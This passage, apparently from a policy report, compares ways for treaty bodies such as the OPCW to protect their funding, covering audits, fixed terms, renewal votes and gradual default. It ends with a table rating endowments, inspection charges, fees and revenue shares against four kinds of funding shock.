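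The first is *independent audit*. Members would appoint an outside auditor, publish the findings and require the secretariat to answer each one by a deadline. Auditors also need enough staff and access. GAO reported that the OPCW's oversight office had only one person doing internal audits in 2000 and used just a third of its staff resources for audit in 2002. GAO's own investigators could meet few officials when they visited The Hague. Members could strengthen audits by making part of the next year's spending conditional on the secretariat's answers. A condition on 5% of the example budget would hold back €10 million, which would be uncomfortable for managers but not stop inspections. An auditor can show that money was wasted, but cannot decide whether members still want the work that the money paid for.

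*Fixed terms* would limit how long one person controlled a secure income. The head of the secretariat could serve a single six-year term, and so would not need to please large contributors to win a second. But members could be left with a poor manager for several years. In 2002 the OPCW's members removed José Bustani instead of waiting for his term to end. Founders could allow dismissal for serious misconduct, with a tribunal deciding what counts, but members still could not remove a head just because they thought he or she was doing a bad job.

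*Renewal votes* would make members decide periodically whether the special income should continue. Voting every ten years instead of annually gives a large payer one opportunity to demand concessions rather than ten, but that one vote decides the organization's future. The two Iraqi arrangements show why it matters what happens when members cannot agree. The oil programme lapsed unless the Security Council renewed it, which gave leverage to any permanent member that wanted to end it. UNMOVIC lasted four years after the invasion because it continued until the Council agreed to close it.

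A gradual default would be a middle option. If members failed to renew the income, it could fall by a fifth of its original level each year, from €200 million to €160 million, then €120 million, and so on. The organization would have time to find other money, and a government that wanted to close it would have to wait. If members got their endowment capital back when a renewal vote failed, state A could gain €1.25 billion by voting no. To prevent this, the treaty could freeze the payout and keep the capital until members agreed on a new use for it.

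Under any of these rules, a legislature would lose the power it has under yearly dues to stop paying in a given year for a reason it decided on that year. Some governments will regard that power as an essential democratic right and will probably refuse to fund a secretariat entirely from other income. They may be more willing to accept such income for the inspections that all sides want to protect, while continuing to vote each year on the rest of the budget.

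### The four sources compared

The table assumes that each source is already working when funding problems begin. A "slow squeeze" means years of budgets that fail to keep up with costs.

| Source | Slow squeeze | Late payment | Full stop by a large payer | Withdrawal from the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Protects if returns cover the payout, inflation and growth in the workload | Protects, because nobody has to pay a yearly bill | Protects, except when markets fall and payouts stop | Protects if the treaty bars refunds |
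| Charges to inspected states | Protects in part, if charges follow actual costs | Fails when states pay afterwards; protects when they pay in advance | Fails once any deposit runs out; the largest payers may also host the most sites | Fails, because the charges end with the inspections |
| Fees for a service | Protects in part; income follows demand, and members still approve spending | Protects if users pay before they receive the service | Protects against unpaid dues, but not if the state forbids its companies to pay | Fails for that state's companies; others keep paying |
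| Share of a controlled revenue stream | Protects if the share is a fixed percentage and the revenue grows with costs | Protects if the organization receives its share first | Fails if the state stops the sales or blocks renewal | Fails unless the organization still controls the account |
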